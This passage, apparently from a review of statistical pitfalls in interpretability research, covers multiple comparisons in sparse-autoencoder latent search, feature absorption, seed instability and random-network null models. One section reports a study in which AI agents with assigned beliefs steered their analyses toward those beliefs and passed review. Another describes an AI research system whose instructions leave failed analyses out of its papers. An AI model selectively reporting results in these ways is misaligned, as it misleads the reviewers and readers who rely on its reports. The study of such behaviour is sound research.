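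On 100 fresh texts, the chosen latent has an expected correlation of zero, and 19 times out of 20 the observed value will lie between about −0.2 and 0.2. Its earlier high score came from the particular 100 texts the researcher used to choose it.

Adding candidates slowly raises the highest correlation expected by chance. The simple formula gives 0.37 for a thousand candidates and 0.53 for a million. Adding inputs has a much larger effect, and 1,000 texts would lower the correlation to 0.15 for the dictionary of 73,728 candidates.

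The count of 3,700 holds on average even if the latents are correlated with one another. The best correlation does depend on their independence, because near-duplicate latents give the search fewer independent chances to find a high correlation. This effect may be small, since the distribution of the best correlation changed little when Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 candidates and made 500 of them strongly correlated.

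### Correcting for the search

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Each latent must then pass at a level of about 7 in 10 million, which requires a correlation of about 0.50 under the normal approximation and 0.47 under the exact distribution. In at least 95% of such searches, no meaningless latent will pass.

A threshold this strict can exclude latents that do correlate with gratitude. With 100 texts, a latent whose true correlation is 0.3 would clear the threshold only about 2% of the time, and would beat the best of the meaningless latents less than 10% of the time. With 400 texts, the threshold falls to about 0.25, and the same latent would clear it nearly 90% of the time.

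Real latents also fit the normal approximation badly, because most of them are zero on most inputs. Suppose that only five of the 100 texts express gratitude, and that each latent is active on two random texts, always at the same strength. The chance that both texts are among the five is 10 in 4,950, or 1 in 495, so about 149 of the 73,728 latents would fire only on grateful texts. Each of these would have a correlation of 0.62 with gratitude, well above the Bonferroni threshold, but only because that threshold was wrongly calculated from a normal curve. A test that counted the combinations would not find them significant, because 1 in 495 is far more than the 7 in ten million that the correction allows.

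A less strict approach is to accept some false discoveries and limit their share. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this for Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. For each latent, the method generates a decoy, a column of random numbers that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection to the labels. A latent counts as a discovery only if it predicts the labels better than its decoy by some margin. The number of latents that do worse than their decoys by that margin gives an estimate of how many discoveries are due to chance. Of the 512 most active latents, 129 passed at a target of 10% false discoveries, so about 13 of them should be false. Choosing the 512 beforehand did not bias the result, because activity does not depend on which reviews were labeled positive.

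Enkhbayar concludes that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlation. This doesn't follow, because the method limits false discoveries, not missed ones. The method also generates its decoys as if latents were normally distributed, which is hard to believe because their values are mostly zero and never negative.

An explanation that uses several latents can fit even better by chance. If a researcher picks the latent that fits best, then repeatedly adds the one that best predicts what is still unexplained, five meaningless latents from the dictionary of 73,728 will reach a combined correlation of about 0.8 on 100 texts. Fan and colleagues give an example from genetics. A standard method selected 25 of 47,292 measurements on 90 people and predicted a gene's activity with a correlation of 0.92, but stepwise selection from 47,292 columns of noise could reach a correlation above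 0.99. The 25 measurements may still be relevant, but the correlation of 0.92 is not evidence that they are.

Similar arithmetic applies to explaining a single output. In the earlier mushroom photograph example, a researcher who already knew the answer looked through forty active latents for a label that fitted it. If each irrelevant label has a 5% chance of seeming to fit, there is an 87% chance that at least one of forty will. If the latents are polysemantic and each has three plausible labels, there are 120 labels and the chance rises to 99.8%.

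### Matches that survive fresh examples

Now suppose that a neuron fires for academic citations (feature A) or Korean text (feature B), and that the researcher's data are English-language physics papers. She labels the neuron "citations". The label correctly predicts every activation in another hundred papers from the same collection, then in another million. It succeeds because the neuron does respond to citations, not by luck. But it fails on the first Korean newspaper she tries.

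The labels "citations" and "citations or Korean text" make the same predictions for all inputs without Korean, so a researcher can't distinguish them using such inputs, however many she tests. Including Korean only rarely helps little. If one text in 10,000 contains it, a test on 1,000 held-out texts has a 90% chance of including none, and the researcher would need about 30,000 texts for a 95% chance of including at least one. She would then see about three failures and might well dismiss them as noise.

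Data from a different source can expose this error. So can an intervention, if the two labels predict different results for it. If she raises the neuron's activation while the network writes and Korean characters become more likely, the label "citations" is incomplete. If she silences the neuron while the network reads physics papers and the network gets worse at predicting citations, she learns nothing about Korean, because both labels predict that result.

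Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general result about what recordings can reveal. Let F(x) be the network's output when a layer has activation x, and suppose that a researcher has recorded x and F(x) for a set of prompts. Take one recorded activation x₁ and a direction ζ at right angles to all the differences between recorded activations, and define another function:

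F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

The added term is zero on every recorded prompt, so every statistic computed from the recordings, including correlations and rank tests, is the same for F and F_ζ. But moving the activation along ζ changes the two outputs by different amounts, and ζ can have any length, so the recordings are compatible with an effect of any size in either direction. In the prompt groups Guo and colleagues used for evaluation, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the recorded activations varied. A researcher who has the network can avoid this problem by running the intervention or by computing the slope of the output with respect to the activation.

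Guo and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, which gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical importance score had selected 39 latents for this task. Switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They disclose that they chose this example after their main analysis, so the overall figures are better evidence. Across four pairs of model and SAE, predictions from the slope had the right direction in 91–97% of the single-latent ablations that changed the output, compared with only 17–35% for predictions from a linear probe. The probe did worse than chance probably in part because it reads only the last position of the prompt, and so predicts no change for a latent that is active only earlier.

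Even the right intervention may leave several explanations possible. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage there recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream. When researchers ablate an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) in a language model, later components can partly compensate, so the measured effect depends on both the head and that compensation.

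### What other sciences called it

Psychologists, neuroscientists and statisticians described most of these mistakes long before anyone searched through SAE features, and their descriptions apply to different steps of interpretability work.

In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing for "hypothesising after the results are known". A researcher finds a pattern, thinks of a hypothesis that explains it, and writes the paper as though the hypothesis had come first. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, point out that passing off such explanations as predictions hides how uncertain they are. In interpretability, for example, a researcher might read a latent's top texts, decide that they are about obligation, and then write in the paper that they tested the hypothesis that the latent represents obligation.

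It is easy to guard against only part of this problem. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI system for scientific research whose published instructions include a "HARKing guard". The system runs a series of analyses and picks the strongest at the end as the paper's main result, provided it survives a correction for the number of tests and isn't just the best of many noisy attempts. That gives some protection against lucky fits. But the instructions also keep failed analyses out of the paper, even a failed primary one, so readers can't tell that the main result wasn't the original hypothesis, which is the problem Kerr complained about.

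*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) summarises Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) as saying that undisclosed flexibility lets an analyst present almost anything as significant. In interpretability, this flexibility comes from the choice of settings, such as the layer, dictionary size, threshold for including a component and ablation method. When Mahale varied seven settings of a circuit search on one small model, 73.2% of pairs of analyses led to different statements about how the model worked.

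Gelman and Loken's "garden of forking paths" argument applies even to researchers who run only one test. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) explain in *ForkSCOPE* that the reported p-value can be invalid because the researcher chose the test after seeing the data. Suppose a researcher compares two meaningless latents by eye and tests only the more promising one. She would have tested the other if the data had come out differently, so her chance of a false positive is nearly 10%, not 5%. Interpretability researchers do this when they look at examples before deciding what to test, and they can do it without being dishonest or even noticing.

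Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009) documented circular analysis in neuroscience, where researchers selected brain regions by their response in a scan and then measured that response using the same scan. The correlation of 0.43 above is circular because the same 100 texts were used to choose the latent and to score it. This error arises when researchers measure the size of an effect. A related error is ignoring the number of tests, which led to apparent brain activity in a dead salmon in another 2009 study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from that result. Preregistration is the usual remedy for choices made after seeing the data, because it fixes them beforehand.

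### Opposite conclusions that pass review

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether reviewers notice when an analyst has steered towards a conclusion. They used AI agents, whose every step they could record. They chose four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass. For each question, they gave every agent the same data and a short paragraph expressing one of two opposing beliefs. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and none to look for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. With 20 agents per belief on each question, this produced 160 reports.

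The agents tended to report results that fit their beliefs. On immigration, the average gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. The agents' results were nearly identical in the first round but diverged as they decided what to try next, and their choice of final model widened the gap further. When two agents saw nearly the same negative estimate, the one with the anti-immigration belief accepted it as the finding, while the other blamed differences between countries and added controls. An interpretability researcher can do the same by accepting an ablation result when it shows the expected effect and blaming the ablation method when it doesn't.

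Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relation to welfare attitudes. The two groups still reported opposing results, and the gap between them was about two fifths as large as on the real data.

An AI reviewer from a different company's model family passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), with no significant difference in pass rate between opposing beliefs. People with doctoral-level training in statistics judged a sample of 40 reports, with three judgments per report, without knowing that an AI had written the analyses. A majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%). These figures probably overstate the quality of the analyses somewhat. Another agent had checked the reports and repaired errors before the review, and the human reviewers agreed with one another only weakly. The main result doesn't depend on the exact pass rate, because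 the reviewers saw a summary of one model and not the 99 that the agent had passed over. Even a perfect reviewer couldn't have detected the selection from that summary.

As a remedy, Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with the whole range of results from acceptable analyses. Their m-value is the probability that an analysis drawn from that range would give a result at least as extreme. They estimated the range for the immigration question from 4,392 models that the agents fitted and that passed review. Of the analyses that human teams had reported, 13.5% were among the most extreme 5%. The method's weakness is that the range depends on what the agents happened to try, and some of them had been assigned beliefs. A result with a small m-value is unusual among those analyses but may still come from the right one.

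The same mechanism can easily affect research on neural network internals, although none of the four questions is about them. A researcher who believes that a network has a certain feature can choose among layers, latents, prompts and labels, and readers usually see only the final choice. Each agent costs about $1.68 and takes about 15 minutes, so almost anyone could run such a search.

### When the chosen reading is true

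An interpretation found by looking at the data can still be true, and many true ones could hardly be found otherwise. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, quote John Tukey's question "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" In their simulations, they picked the largest of several noisy measurements and computed an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value, as if they had chosen that measurement in advance. The interval contained the true value less than 1% of the time when there was no real signal, and 88.8% of the time when the signal was strong. Selection did little harm with a strong signal because the largest measurement was then nearly always the one with the largest true value.

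The researcher rarely knows which situation she is in. In another simulation, Neufeld and colleagues gave one candidate a real effect and the rest none. The ordinary interval was correct 93.6% of the time when the procedure picked the right candidate, and never when it picked a wrong one. A reader can't tell from the interval alone whether the procedure chose correctly.

Selection changes how much a good fit counts as evidence. Suppose that exactly one of the forty active latents from earlier has a label that describes what the network did. The right label fits the output 90% of the time, and each wrong one fits 5% of the time. A label picked without seeing the output is right 2.5% of the time, while a label picked at random from those that fit is right about 40% of the time, so seeing the output does help. If the chosen label then correctly predicts a fresh output, the probability that it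 is right rises to about 92%, because a right label is 18 times as likely as a wrong one to make that prediction.

The 40% figure depends on one of the labels being right. If the researcher doesn't know that, finding a label that fits is very weak evidence that any of them is right, since it happens 99% of the time when the right label is among the forty and 87% of the time when it isn't. Choosing among forty labels has reduced an 18:1 ratio to about 1.1:1. Testing the chosen label on a fresh output restores the 18:1 ratio if the rival explanation is that the label fit by luck. But if the rival to "citations" is "citations or Korean text", and the fresh input is another physics paper, both labels predict the same thing and the ratio is exactly 1:1, however many papers she tries.

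## Labels read from the strongest examples

A label can correctly describe a neuron's response to physics papers but miss that the neuron also responds to Korean text. In 2021, researchers at Google found real cases where a neuron's meaning had seemed obvious from the sentences that activated it most, but those sentences showed only part of what it responded to. SAE latents are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but people also label them from their strongest examples, and SAE training introduces some additional errors.

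### Neuron 221

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's final layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, which the researchers treated as the activations of 768 neurons. They ran many sentences through the model and looked at the ones that produced the highest values for each neuron.

The top sentences for neuron 221 suggested a different label in each of three datasets. In a collection of Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a sample of novels, they were about people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

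To find out how common this was, the researchers added a random sample of Wikipedia, which brought the total to 624,712 sentences from four corpora. They picked neurons at random and generated random directions. Two annotators judged whether each set of ten sentences had anything in common. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the ten were top examples or a random draw.

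| The ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators found far fewer patterns in the random draws, so they weren't just imagining them. But a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the corpora, and random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. So a pattern in the top ten examples is very weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

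The samples are small. The counts for the four corpora add up to 25, so each "neuron" in the table seems to be one neuron in one corpus, and the average of 2.5 probably comes from a few neurons. But the gap between 80% and 14% is still too large to be due to sampling chance.

### Why almost any direction gives a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each corpus covers a narrow range of English and occupies its own region of activation space. A linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only the sentence's 768 activation values. The top sentences from Quora and from the novels therefore come from different regions, so there is no reason to expect them to be about the same thing.

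Another cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they share a topic. That topic may not be what the direction represents, and the top sentences from another dataset may share a different one. The researchers tested this by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026, on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they hadn't (0.010). The difference is statistically clear, but both values are so low that this closeness may explain only part of the effect.

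The third cause is the annotators, who varied a lot. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets and another found 40 in 25.

The illusion remained when the researchers removed the most unusual 1% of Quora sentences, and when they removed the most unusual 10%. A few odd sentences could also have produced the illusion, because they recurred so often among the strongest examples. The most unusual 1% filled 48% of the top places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the strongest examples for 56 neurons.

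They distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept. A global concept has a direction that works everywhere, so moving along it from any starting point leads to more and more sentences about, say, mathematics. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one corpus lies. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept increases.

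The researchers looked for directions by sorting each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checking whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This should happen by chance for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four corpora, so BERT does have some global directions. A researcher with one corpus can't distinguish them from the much more common directions that wouldn't hold in other corpora.

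### Splitting and absorption

SAEs were meant to find better units than neurons, but their latents depend on the size of the dictionary. A single latent for mathematics in a small dictionary may become separate latents for algebra and geometry in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, where one latent responds to words starting with a lower-case "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm if the researcher notices both latents, because each has a sensible label.

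Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied it by asking a model for the first letters of words, since the right answers are clear. They gave the model examples such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, then asked for the first letter of another word. They also trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the latent that best matched each probe.

For S, this was latent 6510, which identified words starting with S quite well. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses into one number, was 0.81 out of 1. But it didn't activate on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could name it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activated instead. Ablating latent 1085 affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085 and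 repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. So the latent for "short" was also passing on the information that the word starts with S to the rest of the network.

This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles. Ignoring whatever is specific to sand, the activation for "sand" is p. The activation for "short" is p + c. A dictionary with one latent for each direction must activate both at strength 1 to reconstruct "short", for a penalty of 2λ. If the second latent instead has the direction (p + c)/√2, it can reconstruct "short" equally well on its own at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ.

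For this to work, the first latent must be off whenever the second is on. An encoder can do this by computing the first latent's strength from p − c, which gives 1 for "sand" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". The first latent still has exactly the right direction, but "short" is missing from the words that activate it.

Chanin and colleagues produced the same result in a toy model with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE showed absorption. The features were sparse, linear and orthogonal, and each could have its own latent, so absorption doesn't require superposition or too few latents.

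A list of top examples can't show which words fail to activate a latent, because only words that activate it get onto the list. Every word on the list for latent 6510 starts with S. To find the S words that are missing, the researcher would need a separate list of words starting with S, made without using the latent.

Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds trained on Gemma-2-2B, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. They probably undercounted it, because their measure requires the letter's own latents to be completely off and a single other latent to replace them, so it misses cases where several latents replace them together. First letters are unusually easy to check, and *Tree SAE* (2026), which tries to learn hierarchies of features, still measures absorption with the same task. We know much less about how common absorption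 is for a concept like deception, where nobody can look up the right answers.

### Dictionaries that are too narrow

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes another problem. When a dictionary has no room for a feature, its latents for related features pick up a bit of the missing one, because this lowers the reconstruction error (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*).

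Suppose two features, "dog" and "puppy", have directions at right angles. "Dog" occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both occur on another 10%, and "puppy" never occurs without "dog". The SAE has one latent, whose strength is the activation's value along its direction. If the latent points exactly along "dog", the squared error is 1 whenever there is a puppy, which averages 0.10 over all inputs. The error is lowest when the latent tilts 17 degrees towards "puppy". This makes the reconstruction slightly worse for ordinary dogs but much better for puppies, and the average error falls to 0.07.

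The tilted latent activates at 0.96 on an adult dog and 1.25 on a puppy. Its top examples will all be puppies, though three quarters of the inputs that activate it contain no puppies. A researcher who reads only the top examples will label it "puppies". In a wider dictionary with absorption, the same two features would produce a "dog" latent that never activates on puppies.

Hedging can occur even when the features don't form a hierarchy. In the toy experiments of Chanin and colleagues, when two features tended to occur together, the latent for one also mixed in some of the other, though a strong enough sparsity penalty could prevent this. When the two features tended to avoid each other, the latent mixed in a negative amount of the other feature, and the penalty didn't help.

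To measure hedging in real models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued the training, and checked whether the old latents' directions had shifted more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. The old latents would be expected to shift this way if they had been carrying parts of features that now had their own latents. Absorption can't explain the shift, because it affects when an old latent activates, not its direction. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but they still found some at 65,536, the largest size they tried. Enlarging the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which make small groups of latents rebuild the activation on their own, reduce absorption but increase hedging.

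### A different seed, a different dictionary

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They then paired each latent in one dictionary with one in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its direction and its encoder weights both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were shared for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B.

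The latents without a partner were harder to interpret on average, but many had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of how well the label predicted the latent's activity. The closest available partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast, but it shows that a latent with a convincing label may not reappear in another run.

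This also gives a researcher more candidates to choose from. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in each dictionary had no partner in any of the other eight. Someone who trains all nine has about 100,000 latents that appear in only one dictionary. If she reports the latent that best fits her explanation and mentions only the dictionary it came from, readers will badly underestimate how many candidates she searched.

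Some SAEs are more stable than this. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports training results that were robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose mention earlier studies in which more than 90% of latents matched. Those studies used smaller dictionaries and the kind of SAE described earlier, with a ReLU and a penalty on total strength. In Paulo and Belrose's own comparison, such SAEs were also more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero.

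Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give another reason to worry less. The latents that change from run to run contribute little to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and most respond to rare surface forms of text. On this account, these latents as a group also occupy much the same part of activation space each time, but different runs can divide it up differently, just as many pairs of directions can describe the same points in a plane. That is reassuring about the reconstruction, but less so about labels, because they describe the individual latents, which can change from run to run.

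### The latents that are active most

Latents also differ in how much of an explanation they account for. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that evaluations shouldn't weight every latent equally. They start from the atomic interpretable unit, a basic item that an explanation can credit without breaking it down further. Ideally, a dictionary would match these units to concepts one-to-one. They then rank latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on an input. In the median SAE, the ten latents that activate most often, out of thousands, account for 7.8% of this total.

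In Zhang and Wang's test, a language model writes a label from texts that strongly activate a latent. A second model then uses the label to rank three new texts, which have low, medium and high activation. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. They applied the test to more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs. The order was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The dominant latents scored lower in 65.2% of the SAEs.

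That difference is statistically solid but small, and it wasn't significant for two of the seven SAE designs. The paper proposes that it reflects hidden polysemanticity, but a latent with one broad meaning, such as "formal writing", could also be hard to rank from a short label. Two checks make the paper's interpretation more plausible. The gap persisted among latents that activate equally often, and in synthetic data with known concepts, dominant latents were less likely to activate for only one concept. But dominance measures activation, not influence on the output, so the claim that these latents contribute most to the model's computation needs separate evidence.

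The result on redundancy is stronger. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of latents appeared in these pairs 1.64 times as often as expected from its share of all latents. Someone explaining an output may therefore list several latents with different labels that all push the network in similar directions.

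### Latents compared with neurons

Latents may still be better than neurons. The best-known evidence for them is in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They first checked whether the latents simply matched individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3.

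They then drew 100 latents and 100 neurons at random. A larger model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote a label for each and used the label to predict activations on held-out text. The predictions were significantly better for latents. The researchers also read through random samples of 50 latents and 50 neurons. They found the latents much easier to interpret, while the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. Random sampling matters because an SAE with millions of latents will always contain some that are easy to interpret. Neurons are a modest standard for comparison, though, since BERT's neurons did no better than random directions.

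Some individual latents also passed tests that neuron 221 would have failed. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it responded to pictures of the bridge although the SAE had been trained only on text. Another activated on a misspelt variable name in Python code. The researchers then tried other inputs, each of which could have proved their current label wrong. The latent activated on the same mistake in two other programming languages but not on a typo in ordinary English. It also activated on other bugs, such as division by zero, so they widened the label from typos in code to errors in code.

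Templeton and colleagues chose their four main examples for being straightforward, and they acknowledge what they couldn't measure. They could check whether a concept was present when its latent was active, and for strong activations it nearly always was. They had much more trouble checking whether the latent activates whenever the concept is present. Absorption causes failures of this second kind, so a latent can do very well on the first check and still miss instances of its concept.

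### Features of the data or of the model

A more basic objection to reading meaning from activations, even when the latents look clean, is that an SAE is trained to describe the activations, which contain patterns from the data that the network may never use.

Suppose a network adds two numbers, x and y. In all of its data y happens to be the square of x, so the points (x, y) lie on a curve. An SAE trained on these points may learn one latent for each stretch of the curve, and a researcher could accurately label one of them "x is near 2". But the network's computation doesn't depend on the curve, and it would add any two numbers the same way.

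The SAE can also divide information differently from the network. Suppose a network represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. Describing a red square as "red" plus "square" takes two latents. A single "red square" latent is penalised less, by the same arithmetic as for "short", so the SAE will tend to learn the four combinations. Their labels will be correct for every input, including new ones, but will describe units that the later layers don't use.

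Researchers usually reply that they can test a label by intervening. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Holding the code-error latent high made the model report an error in correct code. When the code did have a bug, holding the latent strongly negative made the model give the output that the code would have produced without the bug. The researchers chose the labels from texts that activate the latents, then intervened on prompts where the latents were inactive. This is a real test, because changing a pattern that the network ignores should not produce the behavior that the label predicts.

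But a latent can pass without being one of the network's own units. In the adding network, pushing the activation along the "x is near 2" latent does raise the output, because that direction contains some x and some y. A more informative experiment would use a point off the curve, such as x = 2 and y = 9. If the output is 11, the network treats the two numbers independently. Similarly, a researcher could change red to blue in the activation for a square, check whether only the answers about colour change, and then repeat this for a circle. These experiments distinguish between the two accounts, but the researcher has to think of the alternative first. Very large interventions, like the one on the bridge latent, can also activate features nobody meant to change, as in the pentagon example.

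Zhang and Wang show how an intervention can correct what labels suggest. In an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, one latent activates on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they activated 316 and 57 times but coincided only 7 times, so their top examples would give two quite different labels. Zhang and Wang then added each latent's direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both directions made the same word, "aim", more likely to come next, and their overall effects on the output were nearly identical (cosine similarity 0.94). The labels describe a real difference in when the latents activate, but the latents hardly differ in their effect on the output. This was a single pair, though about a fifth of all the pairs with similar directions that they examined also activated at largely separate places in the text.

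## Explanations found in random networks

If an SAE can learn patterns in the data that the network never uses, it might produce convincing latents even for a network that has learned nothing. Researchers can test this by running their whole method on a network with random weights and checking whether it still produces an explanation. The random network is a null model, a comparison system that lacks the structure they claim to have found. If its explanation looks as good as the real network's, the quality of the explanation isn't evidence that the real network learned anything.

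### A salmon and a saliency map

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts the best-known null model, a dead salmon. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put the salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time, with no correction for the number of tests, found places in the salmon's brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. Because the salmon was dead, nobody could defend the result as a discovery, as somebody could have if the subject had been alive.

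Adebayo and colleagues applied the same reasoning to image classifiers in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputed its saliency maps. Some of the maps still looked plausible. If a map outlines a bird even when the network can't recognise anything, the outline probably comes from the edges in the photograph, so a similar outline from the trained network is weak evidence that it recognised the bird.

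### Comparing with a hundred random networks

Neuroscientists can't rewire a brain at random and scan it again, but AI researchers can easily do the equivalent. Since one random network might be unusual, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends using many and computing

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. The score can be anything that measures how good an explanation is, such as a probe's accuracy. If none of 20 random networks matches the real one, p is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 random networks, it can fall to just under 0.01.

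The researcher has to repeat every step on each random network, including her own choices. If she reports the best of twelve layers in the real network, she must also take the best of twelve in each random one, so that every network has the same number of chances to produce a good result.

The paper applies this test to BERT. Probes on every layer predicted whether a film review was positive or negative far better than guessing. But when the researchers trained the same probes on 100 random versions of BERT, the probes on the real network did not do significantly better at any layer. A random BERT has learned nothing about sentiment, but it starts from a fixed vector for each word, so reviews containing "terrible" share a pattern that a probe can learn. In a second experiment, probes predicted each word's part of speech, and only those on BERT's middle layers beat the probes on the random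 networks.

The meaning of a comparison with a random network depends on which parts are random. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The null models kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that the network starts from) but had random weights in the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through the random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. So the trained later layers add some geographic information, but the embeddings already contain most of what a probe finds there. Randomising the embeddings too would instead have tested whether training taught the network any geography at all.

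### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained separate SAEs on five versions of each. For each SAE, a language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen latents, and the researchers scored how well each label predicted where its latent was active. The table shows the results for the largest model.

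| Version | Weights after the embeddings | Vector for each word | Label scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | Trained | Trained | High |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained | Close to trained |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random but fixed | Close to trained |
| Step 0 | The model's own weights before training | Random but fixed | Close to trained |
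| Control | Trained | New noise at every occurrence | Near chance |

In the control, which is the most informative row, the network kept its trained weights but each word got a different random vector every time it appeared. The label scores fell sharply, which shows that the scoring procedure does not give everything a high score. It also suggests that high scores depend much more on words having consistent vectors than on the network having learned anything.

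In the smallest models, labels for random networks scored noticeably worse than labels for trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores distinguished trained single-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues also mention a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is different because a rare word usually has a specific meaning, so its occurrences already form a sparse, meaningful feature. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare or easy to identify from the input.

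The latents in the random and trained networks differed more than their scores did. In one random network, a latent was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model labelled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. That label is more elaborate than necessary, since "the letters *Stark*" fully describes the examples. In the trained network, one latent responded to "Development" and "Authority" in names such as "Economic Development Authority", and its label was about economic development and business.

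Heap and colleagues measured this difference using the entropy of a latent's activation over words (more precisely, over tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads). If a share pᵢ of the latent's total activation falls on token i, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

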